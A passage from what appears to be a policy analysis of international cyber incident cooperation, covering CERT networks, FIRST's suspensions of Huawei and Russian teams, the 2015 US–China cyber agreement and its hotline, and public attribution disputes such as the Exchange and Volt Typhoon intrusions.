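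Thirty-two cases in four months is about two a week, which is enough to show a working routine, though not a very busy one between countries of this size. Huang gives no response rate more precise than "most". He also doesn't say what the cases were about, or whether "handled" means that CNCERT cleaned a machine, passed the message on or closed the file. The figure comes from only one side, when Beijing wanted to show that it was cooperative, and it doesn't cover how American teams treated Chinese requests.

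American investigators who believed that the Chinese state was behind an intrusion had little reason to send their evidence to CNCERT, China's state-run emergency team. They could, however, safely report a fraudulent banking website on a Chinese server. CNCERT may therefore have dealt with most of the reports it received while the Americans withheld the cases that worried them most.

The teams of China, Japan and South Korea have a more formal arrangement. They signed a memorandum in 2011 and have held yearly meetings since 2013. The meetings began even though relations between Beijing and Tokyo were then at a low point over a group of islands that both claim. It may have helped that neither the Japanese nor the South Korean team is part of a foreign or defence ministry. Japan's JPCERT/CC is an independent non-profit body, and South Korea's KrCERT/CC belongs to a public agency for internet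 security. The meetings show that the teams are in contact, but data on requests and replies would be needed to show how much they help each other.

Annual reports supply only part of that data, because most national teams count their workload. JPCERT/CC, for example, counts the reports it receives separately from the cases in which it asks somebody to fix a problem. The number of reports can rise because ten people reported one website, or because a partner switched on an automatic feed. The number of cases is more relevant here, but it counts only requests sent, so a yearly total can hide a partner that never replies. Judging the exchange between two countries would require knowing how many requests went each way, how many a person answered, how long the answers took and whether the malicious traffic stopped.

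### Why technicians cooperate when diplomats do not

Researchers have treated these contacts as a form of diplomacy. Tanczer, Brass and Carr interviewed members of response teams for a 2018 article in *Global Policy*. They argue that the teams form an epistemic community, a group of experts across countries who share knowledge and standards for good work, and that such a community can sometimes get around geopolitical tensions in a way that political actors cannot. Interviews show how practitioners see themselves, but practitioners may well overstate their independence.

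Shared professional norms are one of four explanations that fit the cases above. Another is reciprocity, since the team that asks for help with a server this week will receive a similar request next week. The third is personal trust, which is why FIRST puts so much effort into conferences. The fourth is the narrow content of the messages. Responding to a message about a malicious file requires nothing that a government would mind giving, and both sides usually want the file gone.

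I think the exchanges depend more on their narrow content than the literature on expert communities suggests. If professional norms alone were enough, I would expect the exchanges to cover serious intrusions as well as petty crime, and Huang's complaint suggests they did not.

 Common interest explains the pattern more simply, since neither government gained anything from a fraudulent banking website.

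Governments have placed some national teams under intelligence, security or party bodies. Britain moved its team into the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, in 2016. Australia and Canada made similar moves in 2018. That year China transferred the centre that runs CNCERT from the industry ministry to the Communist Party's cyberspace office, which also oversees online censorship. In Russia, the domestic security service, the FSB, set up the national computer incident centre, which the government has since named as a contact for the UN directory.

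These changes have not formally pushed the teams out of the network, though they should have if foreign teams cooperated only with colleagues they regarded as neutral. SecurityBrief names the Australian Cyber Security Centre among FIRST's members. FIRST has even admitted a military team, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's announcement, *The Ministry of Defence’s Cyber Incident Response Center is now a member*. But membership is weak evidence of continued cooperation, because a partner can stay in FIRST and quietly share less information.

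The sharing labels offer less protection after such a move. TLP:AMBER+STRICT keeps information inside the recipient's organisation, which FIRST defines as a group with formal membership and common policies. When a CERT belongs to an intelligence agency, that definition can cover the whole agency. The need-to-know rule still applies, and the sender can add a restriction or use TLP:RED. But a colleague who collects foreign intelligence might sincerely believe he needs to know about a newly found flaw. China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities to the state give foreign teams another reason to be careful about what they send.

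### The UN norm on emergency teams

Governments recognised part of this problem in 2015, when a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a norm to protect emergency response teams and prevent their misuse. States should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised teams or knowingly support such activity, and they should not use their own teams for malicious international activity. All the norms in the group's report are voluntary. The General Assembly later endorsed the report.

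CERTs are meant to be treated like medics in war, who may not be attacked and may not fight. These two rules depend on each other. If a government used its CERT to break into foreign networks, other governments would start to treat CERTs as targets, and nobody would send them logs.

The norm's wording leaves gaps. Each state decides which of its teams are "authorised", so it is unclear whether the norm covers the company teams that make up much of FIRST. Spying on a CERT may not count as harm to its systems if the intruder only copies data, although a CERT's mailbox is an attractive target because it holds many messages about who has been broken into and how. The norm also does not clearly forbid a team from passing a foreign colleague's data to its own country's intelligence service, which an outsider would have great difficulty detecting.

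The norm does not require a team to answer messages. Under another norm in the same report, states should respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack. In the substation case, the victim could cite this second norm but had no way to enforce it.

### Huawei's suspension in 2019

The teams' own associations have also excluded members. In May 2019 the US government added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Exporters then needed a licence to send them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) explains. That August the bureau, part of the Commerce Department, revised a temporary licence that had allowed some dealings to continue. FIRST, which is registered in the United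 States, suspended Huawei's response team after taking legal advice.

FIRST said it regretted the decision and had made it to comply with the changing export rules. Its executive director, Chris Gibson, told FierceTelecom that the community should work to limit the effect of sanctions and export controls on incident responders. FIRST planned to discuss Huawei's participation with the company and the Bureau of Industry and Security.

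The suspension cut Huawei off from the FIRST groups that discuss details of threats and from an automated platform for sharing information about malicious software. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that this could make it harder for the company to repair flaws in its own systems. Some of the harm would then fall on its customers in other countries. Individual teams could still write to Huawei, and US rules kept a narrow exception for security research on existing networks, but the company no longer received the general warnings that these channels routinely circulated.

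Two technical standards groups, the Wi-Fi Alliance and the SD Association, also restricted Huawei in 2019 but soon restored its membership, according to ChannelNews' *Huawei Forced To Modify Membership*. FIRST does not appear to have reinstated Huawei. According to the TF-CSIRT directory entry for Huawei's team, last changed in November 2025, the team has not been a FIRST member since 2 September 2019. The US position hardened in August 2020, when the government withdrew the temporary licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*, 2020).

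In 2021 Huawei joined the response-team group of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, sponsored by the national teams of the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, according to Gulf News' *Chinese telecom giants's name was sponsored by UAE and Malaysia entities*. In Europe, TF-CSIRT lists Huawei but declined to accredit it in 2020 and again in 2024. The entry gives no reasons, so attributing the refusals to politics would be speculation.

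### The Russian and Belarusian suspensions of 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European associations were the first to suspend Russian organisations. The TF-CSIRT directory shows that RU-CERT's accreditation, held since 2005, was suspended on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion began. A day later CENTR (2022), the association of European internet domain registries, suspended its Russian member and said it needed to safeguard trust among its members.

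FIRST followed in March. CovertAction Magazine, which takes Russia's side in the dispute, lists eight suspended Russian teams, citing the Russian news organisation RBC. They include RU-CERT, the central bank's team and several company teams, one of them at a subsidiary of the state-controlled bank Sberbank. The magazine says that Belarusian members were also suspended. At least one suspension is certain, because Kaspersky ICS CERT announced its own in *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022).

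The legal basis is less clear than in Huawei's case. Kaspersky mentioned none in its statement, while CovertAction Magazine says that FIRST described the measure as sanctions. A legal reason is plausible, since the United States had by then imposed broad export controls on Russia and Belarus, which FIRST had to obey. But FIRST's decision may also have reflected a loss of trust, as CENTR's openly did.

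Kaspersky's team objected by appealing to the professional norms of impartiality and open cooperation between experts from different countries, and said that the suspension hurt the whole international community. The argument has some force, because the team specialises in industrial control systems, such as those that run substations, and foreign engineers lost a regular source of information about attacks on them. But a Ukrainian team could reasonably worry that details it shared about its defences might reach the Russian state, and a label on an email would not have removed that worry.

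CovertAction Magazine goes much further, claiming that Russian businesses lost timely updates to their virus databases. This is doubtful because companies get those updates mainly from their security software makers. The more likely effect, as with Huawei, was fewer early warnings and fewer colleagues who would answer a call.

There is no public sign that FIRST has reversed the suspensions. Its news feed from late May to mid-November 2026 contains no announcement of a reinstatement, and TF-CSIRT still lists RU-CERT as suspended. Ransomware.live's directory *23 CSIRTs / CERTs in Russian Federation*, updated in July 2026, includes the eight Russian teams with FIRST as the source, but this shows only that their contact details were still in circulation.

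The FSB's incident centre is not among the eight suspended teams, so the suspensions did not remove Russia's official technical contact from the UN directory or formally affect the separate link between emergency teams that Washington and Moscow agreed to in 2013. They mainly affected company teams and a non-profit one, which foreign analysts might have found easier to trust than a security service.

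## The 2015 US–China cyber agreement

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking. They also agreed that officials would answer each other's requests for help with cyber incidents, and that the two countries would set up a hotline. This is the closest cyber precedent for the AI incident channel because the same two governments made both agreements. The hotline and the promise not to steal secrets had different histories.

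### Pressure before the summit

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were taking designs, trade secrets and negotiating positions from American firms to benefit Chinese ones. In February 2013, the American security company Mandiant described a hacking group it called APT1. Mandiant counted 141 victims in 20 industries since 2006 and linked the group to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) (Morrison 2019, *China’s Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*).

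Obama raised the matter with Xi that June. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, was then disclosing how widely the United States itself spied, and Beijing called the American complaints hypocritical. In *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai describe the distinction Washington drew between spying for national security, which all states do, and hacking private companies for commercial gain, which it considered out of bounds.

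In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. It was the first such case against agents of a foreign state, and China responded by suspending a US–China working group on cyber issues. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let his government freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking. That summer, newspapers reported that he was preparing to use it against Chinese firms and officials.

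Xi was due in Washington in late September, and sanctions just before the visit might have led him to cancel it. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, for four days of talks. On 16 September, after the talks had ended, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The presidents announced their agreement on 25 September. The sequence suggests that China's leaders wanted to save the visit, but it doesn't show whether they meant to keep the promise.

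### What the two governments promised

*President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (White House, 2015) contains the American version of the text. It lists the visit's outcomes and places the cyber commitments between military relations and law enforcement.

| Subject | What both governments agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | To answer requests about malicious cyber activity in good time, help to investigate crimes, collect electronic evidence and reduce malicious activity coming from their territory | Deadlines; national law limits the help, and updates on results follow only "as appropriate" |
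| Theft | Not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property meant to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage | The meaning of competitive advantage, and how to check |
| Norms | To promote norms of state behaviour and create a senior experts group; they welcomed the UN experts' report of 2015 | Which norms to promote |
| Dialogue | To hold a first ministerial meeting by the end of 2015, then two a year, to review how quickly and how well each side answers requests | What happens if the answers are poor |
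| Hotline | To escalate issues that arise in responding to requests | Scope and procedures |

The theft clause is narrow. If hackers in China copied an American manufacturer's plans for a navigation system, the United States would have to show that the Chinese government ran or knowingly supported the hackers, and that the purpose was to give a company or an industry an advantage. The same plans could help a missile designer, and the clause doesn't cover theft for that purpose. FireEye, the security company that by then owned Mandiant, used navigation as one of its examples in *Redline Drawn* (2016). It warned that the purposes are hard to tell apart without seeing how the thieves use the data.

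A definition of competitive advantage might have helped a little, though the two governments would have struggled to agree on one. The Strategist, an Australian publication, points out that China's official concept of state security explicitly includes economic security. In 2012, according to US trade officials, a Chinese state oil company asked military intelligence for information on American oil and gas companies to strengthen its hand in negotiations. The 2015 clause seems to forbid exactly that, but an official who regards the oil supply as a security matter might not think of the request as commercial.

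The agreement did not cover espionage for state purposes. Earlier in 2015 the US government had discovered that hackers it suspected of working for China had gained access to personal information that its personnel agency held on more than 22 million people. Repeating that operation would not have broken the agreement, and neither would planting a program in a power grid, as in the example of the substations, because the clause covers only the theft of business information. A victim could still ask for help with the program under the clause on requests.

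The presidents did not agree on any way to verify compliance. Ministers would review how promptly each side answered the other's messages, but no joint body would check whether either side had stopped stealing.

The hotline was also more modest than its name suggests. *Joint Statement*, by then Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson, describes it as a way to deal with urgent issues that officials had not resolved otherwise. For example, if the FBI had asked the Chinese police to disconnect a server and heard nothing, it could use the hotline to take the matter to someone more senior. The two armed forces had a separate arrangement for crisis communications, completed in time for the same summit. No clause required either government to warn the other about an incident that had begun in its own agencies or companies.

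### The dialogue and its hotline

Lynch and Johnson opened the dialogue in Washington on 1 December 2015 with Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), they agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how soon the other side should respond. The public summary doesn't include the deadlines, if there were any.

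Neither the PLA nor the Pentagon appears on the list of delegations. China sent police, party, justice and internet officials, as well as the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service. The hackers whom the United States had charged in 2014 were PLA officers, so the Chinese delegates did not command the units at the centre of the American complaint. The American military seems to have wanted more contact with the PLA on cyber matters, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*. When Americans asked whether articles by Chinese defence analysts on miscalculation reflected wider Chinese thinking, they were told to read only official documents.

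In April 2016 officials held a tabletop exercise on cybercrime and network protection, meant to show each side how the other's agencies and procedures worked. They later called it "informative and effective" but did not publish the scenarios.

The second round took place in Beijing in June. Lynch and Johnson stayed home after a mass shooting in Orlando, and Suzanne Spaulding, an undersecretary at Homeland Security, led the American side. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016), the two sides had settled the hotline's scope, objective and procedures, and planned to test it before September. Almost nine months after the summit, one of the main practical results was a set of temporary email addresses. Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that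 officials were still working on permanent ones.

The hotline had opened by the third round, on 7 December 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) reports that the ministers welcomed the launch and "decided to continue to use the hotline". The phrase implies that somebody had already used it, perhaps only for the test. The ministers planned to exchange malicious internet addresses and malware samples regularly, tell each other how useful the data had been, and keep a joint status report on criminal cases. They also recommended meeting once a year instead of twice. The summary has no figures for requests, replies or calls.

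A month later, Chinese participants in unofficial talks in Beijing said that the email line had handled more than 2,000 incidents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017). Most involved botnets (networks of infected computers), counterfeit websites and website vulnerabilities. The participants were not speaking for their government, and there is no matching American figure.

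If the count began when the email line was set up, around June 2016, it averages nearly 300 incidents a month. For early 2013, CNCERT reported about eight a month from the United States. Part of the increase may be because teams had begun sending long lists of addresses, each counted as an incident. Even so, the line was in regular use for routine technical work.

The hotline was meant to escalate disputes, and there is no public account of either government using it in a serious incident. The emergency teams had already been exchanging information about botnets and fake websites.

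US and Chinese police also cooperated in some cases. *Prospects for U.S.-China Cybercrime Cooperation* (Cheng, 2017), by a former federal prosecutor, describes how Chinese police arrested a man who had broken into about 300 email accounts for paying customers, after an FBI investigation that ended in January 2014. In another case, a Chinese tip led to a 210-month prison sentence for a New York man whose websites offered child pornography. Cheng calls progress in most other cases "at best, incremental". Requests for evidence went through a mutual legal assistance agreement and could take a long time, but investigators of an intrusion need to preserve data quickly. Officers could contact each other directly only if they had already built a relationship.

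### What FireEye counted

By the spring of 2016 it was unclear whether the theft had stopped. Two months after the summit, William Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, had said he saw no sign of change in the private sector (Carrier Management, 2015). By the June round, US officials had still not established that the agreement had reduced hacking against American companies, according to *China, US hold talks to bridge cybersecurity differences* (Shih, 2016).

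FireEye published its study that month. The study covered 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating in China or otherwise supporting Chinese state interests, with data going back to early 2013. It found 262 compromises, which it defined as cases where a group remotely entered a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other places, including one at a private Chinese conglomerate. The data came from FireEye's investigations for clients, the networks it monitored and the threat data its products collected.

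A monthly chart in the study shows how many compromises were active at a time. Segal and Laskai read it as a fall from sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. The chart counts a compromise in every month it lasted, so one group's presence in an American technology company's network from August 2015 to March 2016 counts in eight months. The figures cannot count only new break-ins, because at sixty a month FireEye would have passed its total of 262 within five months.

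So the line on the chart could fall because victims were removing intruders faster, as well as because hackers were breaking in less often. The figures for the last few months are probably also too low, because a study published in June 2016 could not include an April break-in that the company noticed only in the autumn. That would exaggerate the end of the decline, but it can hardly explain why the decline began two years earlier.

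FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It saw a further drop before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment. It concluded that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes" already under way.

The intrusions continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their targets included four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, an American healthcare organisation and an aerospace company. FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets taken from any of these networks after the agreement. In two cases, however, the hackers had gathered files that they were probably about to steal. One set concerned navigation software and the other concerned technology used in US military projects, so China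 could have argued that both sets had a military purpose.

These findings come from one company, FireEye, which saw mainly its own customers and acknowledged that its coverage varied by region. It inferred the 72 groups from traces such as working hours and language settings, and it doubted that the Chinese state directed all of them to the same degree. Some may have been contractors, patriotic volunteers or criminals. FireEye also had an interest in crediting part of the decline to public exposure of Chinese hacking, because Mandiant had published the best-known exposure. However, a security company has little commercial reason to announce that a threat is shrinking.

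American intelligence officials later supported the general finding. Morrison quotes Michael Moss, a senior official, who said in August 2018 that Chinese cyber activity continued "at volumes significantly lower" than before the 2015 commitments. Morrison notes that the government had published no statistics, so outsiders cannot compare its count with FireEye's.

### Why the intrusions declined

Of the American measures, the charges against the five PLA officers best fit the timing, since they came in May 2014, just before the decline began. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline but may explain the further drop before the summit. The charges could have had an effect even if none of the officers ever stood trial. The Strategist suggests that the charges and Mandiant's report showed Beijing that Americans could trace intrusions in detail. Senior Chinese leaders may also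 have learned for the first time how much their own units were doing, and at what risk of detection.

Xi had his own reasons to rein in those units. His anti-corruption campaign began in early 2013, and some PLA hackers may have been stealing for private clients on the side. In February 2014 he took charge of a new party group on internet security. These steps also fit the timing of the decline. The largest reform put the PLA's cyber forces under a new Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015, too late to have started the decline unless units had already changed their work in preparation.

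Segal and Laskai raise the possibility that Beijing never intended to give up commercial theft. They suggest it was already planning to move the work from conspicuous army units to more skilled operators at the Ministry of State Security, and took diplomatic credit for the lull in between. Such a move would look like restraint in FireEye's data, particularly if the new operators belonged to groups that FireEye had not yet identified. FireEye looked for a coordinated change in tactics and found none. One group used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 until June 2016, while another replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them. This is some evidence against a general order to hide better, but it comes only from groups that FireEye could still see.

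The hackers may also have turned to other countries. One group that had broken into several American organisations appears to have stopped doing so by 2015 and moved on to Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye also saw deceptive emails aimed at organisations in Vietnam, Mongolia and Russia, but none of these is among the 25 places where it confirmed compromises. That may be because it had few customers there, in which case its count could have missed a shift towards them.

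Monthly figures by country for the 80 compromises outside the United States might have helped to separate these causes, but FireEye reports only an overall decline across all 26 places. If intrusions fell just as fast in countries that had neither charged Chinese officers nor threatened sanctions, the cause probably lay inside China.

The decline in intrusions began more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it, though it may have helped to keep intrusions low for a while. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in 2018 that the agreement had "a marked effect on how the Chinese were behaving", according to The Hill's *NSA official*. Most likely, exposure, criminal charges and Xi's reforms started the decline, and the agreement helped to sustain it while sanctions remained a threat. The public data are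 not enough to determine how much each contributed.

### How the arrangement lapsed

In April 2017 President Donald Trump and Xi set up four new dialogues, one of which replaced the cyber meetings. The new dialogue met on 4 October 2017, with an agenda that also covered deportations, drugs and fugitives. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* reports that the two sides reaffirmed the 2015 commitments and the documents from the three earlier rounds. They described the hotline more broadly than before, as a line for urgent issues in "significant cybersecurity incidents", and hoped to meet again in 2018.

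A year later, no second meeting had been held. The Diplomat's *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* (2018) described one as hard to imagine during the trade war, and Morrison wrote in April 2019 that the trade dispute might have led to a suspension. Neither government seems to have formally ended the arrangement. It is unknown whether engineers kept using the email line after the ministers stopped meeting.

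Meanwhile, American accusations were increasing. In November 2017, the month after the dialogue, the Justice Department charged three employees of the Chinese security firm Boyusec with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to steal trade secrets, in a report that the administration used to justify tariffs. The Strategist found the report's evidence for the period after 2015 "rather limited", since most of the incidents it described were older. The State Department was more cautious that July, saying only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

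Joyce said in November 2018 that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but he also said that day that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. Both statements can be true, because a state can break a promise not to steal and still steal less than before. But in Insurance Journal's *China Abandons Pledge, Returns to Very Active Hacking of U.S., Report Says* (2019), Adam Meyers, vice president of the security company CrowdStrike, said that Chinese hackers had started to return by 2017 and were "back in full force" throughout 2018.

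The most direct accusation that China had violated the agreement came on 20 December 2018, when the U.S. Department of Justice charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking. The department alleged that they were members of a group called APT10 and acted in association with the Tianjin bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers had allegedly broken into managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses, and used that access to reach the providers' clients in at least a dozen countries.

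Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, said that the alleged activity "violates the commitment" China had made. He inferred the commercial purpose partly from the targets, many of which were in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan had singled out for development. In *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers*, a statement issued the same day, Secretary of State Pompeo and Secretary of Homeland Security Nielsen (2018) were more cautious, writing that the United States was "concerned that this activity violates" the commitments. The 2015 text left this question of purpose open, and the two governments had no agreed procedure for settling it.

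Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying denied that the government had ever taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets, according to Fox Business' *China calls US arrogant and selfish after hacking indictment*. She also said the accusation was fabricated "out of thin air" and urged the United States to withdraw the charges, according to China Daily's *China firmly opposes groundless accusations on cybersecurity issue* (2018).

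Pompeo and Nielsen dated the break-ins at service providers to "at least 2014". If they were right, some state-linked hacking of companies continued through the quiet years by a route that the final victims were less likely to notice. That would support the explanation that China partly hid its theft. The accusation also concerned the Ministry of State Security, whose officials had taken part in the dialogue since its first meeting.

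American officials are not publicly known to have raised APT10 over the hotline before they announced the charges. Doing so would have risked alerting the hackers. The promise about theft may have restrained China for two or three years, but American companies and intelligence agencies could watch for theft in their own networks without any message from Beijing. When they concluded that the theft had resumed, the US government turned to prosecutions and tariffs. On the public record, officials still used the channel mainly to deal with botnets and counterfeit websites.

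## How attribution disputes limit incident notices

China's flat denial of the APT10 charges is typical of public disputes over attribution. These disputes also affect private incident notices, because an official who receives one will wonder whether it is a request for help or the start of an accusation.

### How investigators decide who did it

Investigators usually begin by comparing an intruder's servers, programs and working habits with those from earlier cases. If a program contacts a server that a known group rented last year, the same group may be responsible. Such technical traces link one intrusion to another better than they link a group of hackers to the ministry that pays them.

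Intelligence can provide stronger evidence of who is behind an attack. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, in 2014. The Dutch also took over a security camera near the group's office to see who went in. A picture of a known intelligence officer at the door is far better evidence than a reused server, but the Russians would have removed the camera as soon as the picture was published.

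Investigators also consider motive. A group that breaks into a water utility and takes nothing valuable is probably not after money or secrets, and may want to be able to cause damage later. But several governments may share a motive, and a hacker who wants to provoke a dispute can choose targets that make someone else look responsible.

Attribution is a judgment, often given with a stated level of confidence. When American agencies say "high confidence", they mean that their sources and reasoning are good, not that they are certain.

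A government that blames an incident on another country's security service must leave out its best evidence or risk losing the source. If it leaves the evidence out, the accused government can reply that there is no proof, whether or not it is guilty. The accusation also makes it harder for the accused country's technicians to help. If they seize the server involved and hand over its logs, they may be supplying evidence against their own government, and their superiors will probably prefer a denial.

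### Proof and accountability

Western governments treat public attribution of cyberattacks as a form of accountability. No international court regularly hears such cases, so these governments name the state they hold responsible, often together with allies, and sometimes add sanctions or criminal charges.

Russia and China say that a state should have to offer proof before accusing another state. They can cite the 2015 report by UN experts, which also contained the norm on emergency teams. The experts agreed that signs that an attack came from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations against states "should be substantiated". The United States was part of that consensus, but in 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that international law did not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it responded.

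Both sides can defend their reading because the report doesn't specify who must see the evidence or how much is enough. The demand for proof is also reasonable, because planted evidence can lead a government to accuse the wrong country. Hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left false traces that pointed to North Korea, and the United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence.

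The accused state decides when the proof is good enough. It can keep asking for more, and each answer reveals something about how the victim monitors the accused state's hackers. The victim can instead show some of the secret evidence to friendly governments and ask them to support the charge. That may persuade other countries, but the accused state will see it as its rivals agreeing with each other.

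### The Microsoft Exchange intrusions

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that hackers were using zero-day flaws in Exchange, the email software that many organisations run on their own servers. It blamed a state-sponsored group operating from China. The US government formally attributed the attacks on 19 July, four and a half months later. According to the White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021), hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security had compromised tens of thousands of computers and networks before Microsoft released its fixes.

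In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021), a reporter asked why the attribution had taken so long. An unnamed official said the government had wanted high confidence, technical data that defenders could use, and time to share the details with allies. The European Union, NATO, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all made statements. *The 19th of July*, a case study of the campaign, notes that Japan published its own attribution assessment of the Chinese group APT40 for the first time.

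The US agencies also published more than 50 techniques used by Chinese state-sponsored hackers, with traces that others could search for. This helped defenders, but a list of techniques can't show who employs the people using them. At the same time, the Justice Department announced charges against four Chinese nationals. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes This Attribution of Chinese Hacking Different* (2021), those charges concerned activity from 2011 to 2018, so they could support a claim about the ministry's general conduct but not about Exchange.

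China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said the details the United States had released "do not constitute a complete chain of evidence", according to Bloomberg News' *China denies Microsoft hack, says U.S. and allies ganging up*. He also said that linking an attack to a government requires extra prudence, as China Daily reported, and called the United States the world's largest source of cyber attacks. The public evidence did not fully link the hackers' techniques to China's Ministry of State Security.

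The official on the press call said that American officials had privately raised the Exchange incident with senior Chinese officials before the formal attribution, but didn't say, when asked, how the Chinese had responded. Neither White House document names a channel or gives a date for the conversation. It may have come after the first public accusation, since Microsoft had publicly blamed a Chinese group in March. As the official described it, the Americans made a complaint, with no mention of asking for logs or for help with the clean-up.

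The European Union came closer to asking for help. In its 2021 declaration, republished by Norway's government as *EU-erklæring om Kina*, it urged the Chinese authorities to act on malicious activity conducted "from the territory of China". The EU did not say that the government was responsible, so Beijing could have treated the hackers as criminals and investigated. But according to the Carnegie Endowment, a Chinese spokesperson responded by questioning Europe's independence from Washington. The milder wording doesn't seem to have brought much cooperation later either. In *Cyber* (2025), a statement on an intrusion at the Czech foreign ministry, the EU recalled its 2021 appeal and said that malicious activity linked to China had increased.

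This is a weak test of neutral wording because the EU appealed publicly on the same day its allies accused the Chinese state. A quiet request in March might have received a different answer.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft and the cyber agencies of the United States and four close allies announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into American critical infrastructure. Some of the targets were in Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases. The hackers mostly used tools already on the victims' systems, so they left few programs that investigators could compare with earlier cases.

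The group's motive therefore mattered a great deal. In February 2024 the agencies wrote that it had stayed in some networks for at least five years. Because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, they concluded that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. Its long access to water and energy systems makes that conclusion plausible, but logs alone can hardly prove what a group intends to do.

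In three reports published in 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that the traces led to a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies and companies had invented the Chinese state link to obtain budgets and surveillance powers. It added in its October report that US intelligence had software for planting foreign-language text in malicious programs. Documents leaked from the CIA in 2017 do describe such software, but they don't show that anyone used it here. The center also accused a foreign government of conspiracy on thinner evidence than Beijing demands from others.

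There is no public account of American officials raising Volt Typhoon with China before the first public charge in May 2023. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that they raised it at a confidential meeting in Geneva in December 2024, where a Chinese Foreign Ministry official linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. His remarks were indirect, but the Americans took them as an admission and a warning.

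If the account is accurate, the Americans learned more at that meeting than from three published reports. They heard something about why the hackers were there, which is what a victim most needs to know when judging the risk of war, though they got no technical help. But Beijing did not confirm the American interpretation, and the public knows of the exchange only because someone leaked it to a newspaper. The leak gives Chinese officials good reason to say less at the next meeting.

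### The National Time Service Center

On 19 October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates China's standard time. Banks, power grids and telephone networks depend on accurate time. The ministry said that the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a messaging service on employees' foreign-made phones, and that it later entered the center's computers with stolen login details and used 42 specialised tools.

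A technical analysis published by CNCERT, China's national emergency team, found that one of the tools closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit that had leaked in 2017. The resemblance is relevant evidence, but anybody could have studied or copied the toolkit after the leak. The ministry said it had conclusive proof, but outsiders could not confirm the link to the NSA from the published traces, just as they could not confirm Washington's claim about Exchange.

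China thus named a foreign intelligence service, released technical details and asked the world to trust it on the rest, as it had criticised others for doing. It could reply that its technical analysis was the substantiation the UN report calls for, but Washington could have said the same about its own list of techniques. Both governments seem to demand stronger proof when they are the accused.

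Neither side has described any private contact about the intrusion before China announced it. The ministry says the main activity ended in mid-2024, so officials had more than a year to raise it privately. They announced it during a trade dispute, days before American and Chinese negotiators met in Malaysia. The timing suggests they wanted a public effect, though the investigation may have finished only then. The US embassy did not address the charge directly and responded with complaints about Chinese hacking.

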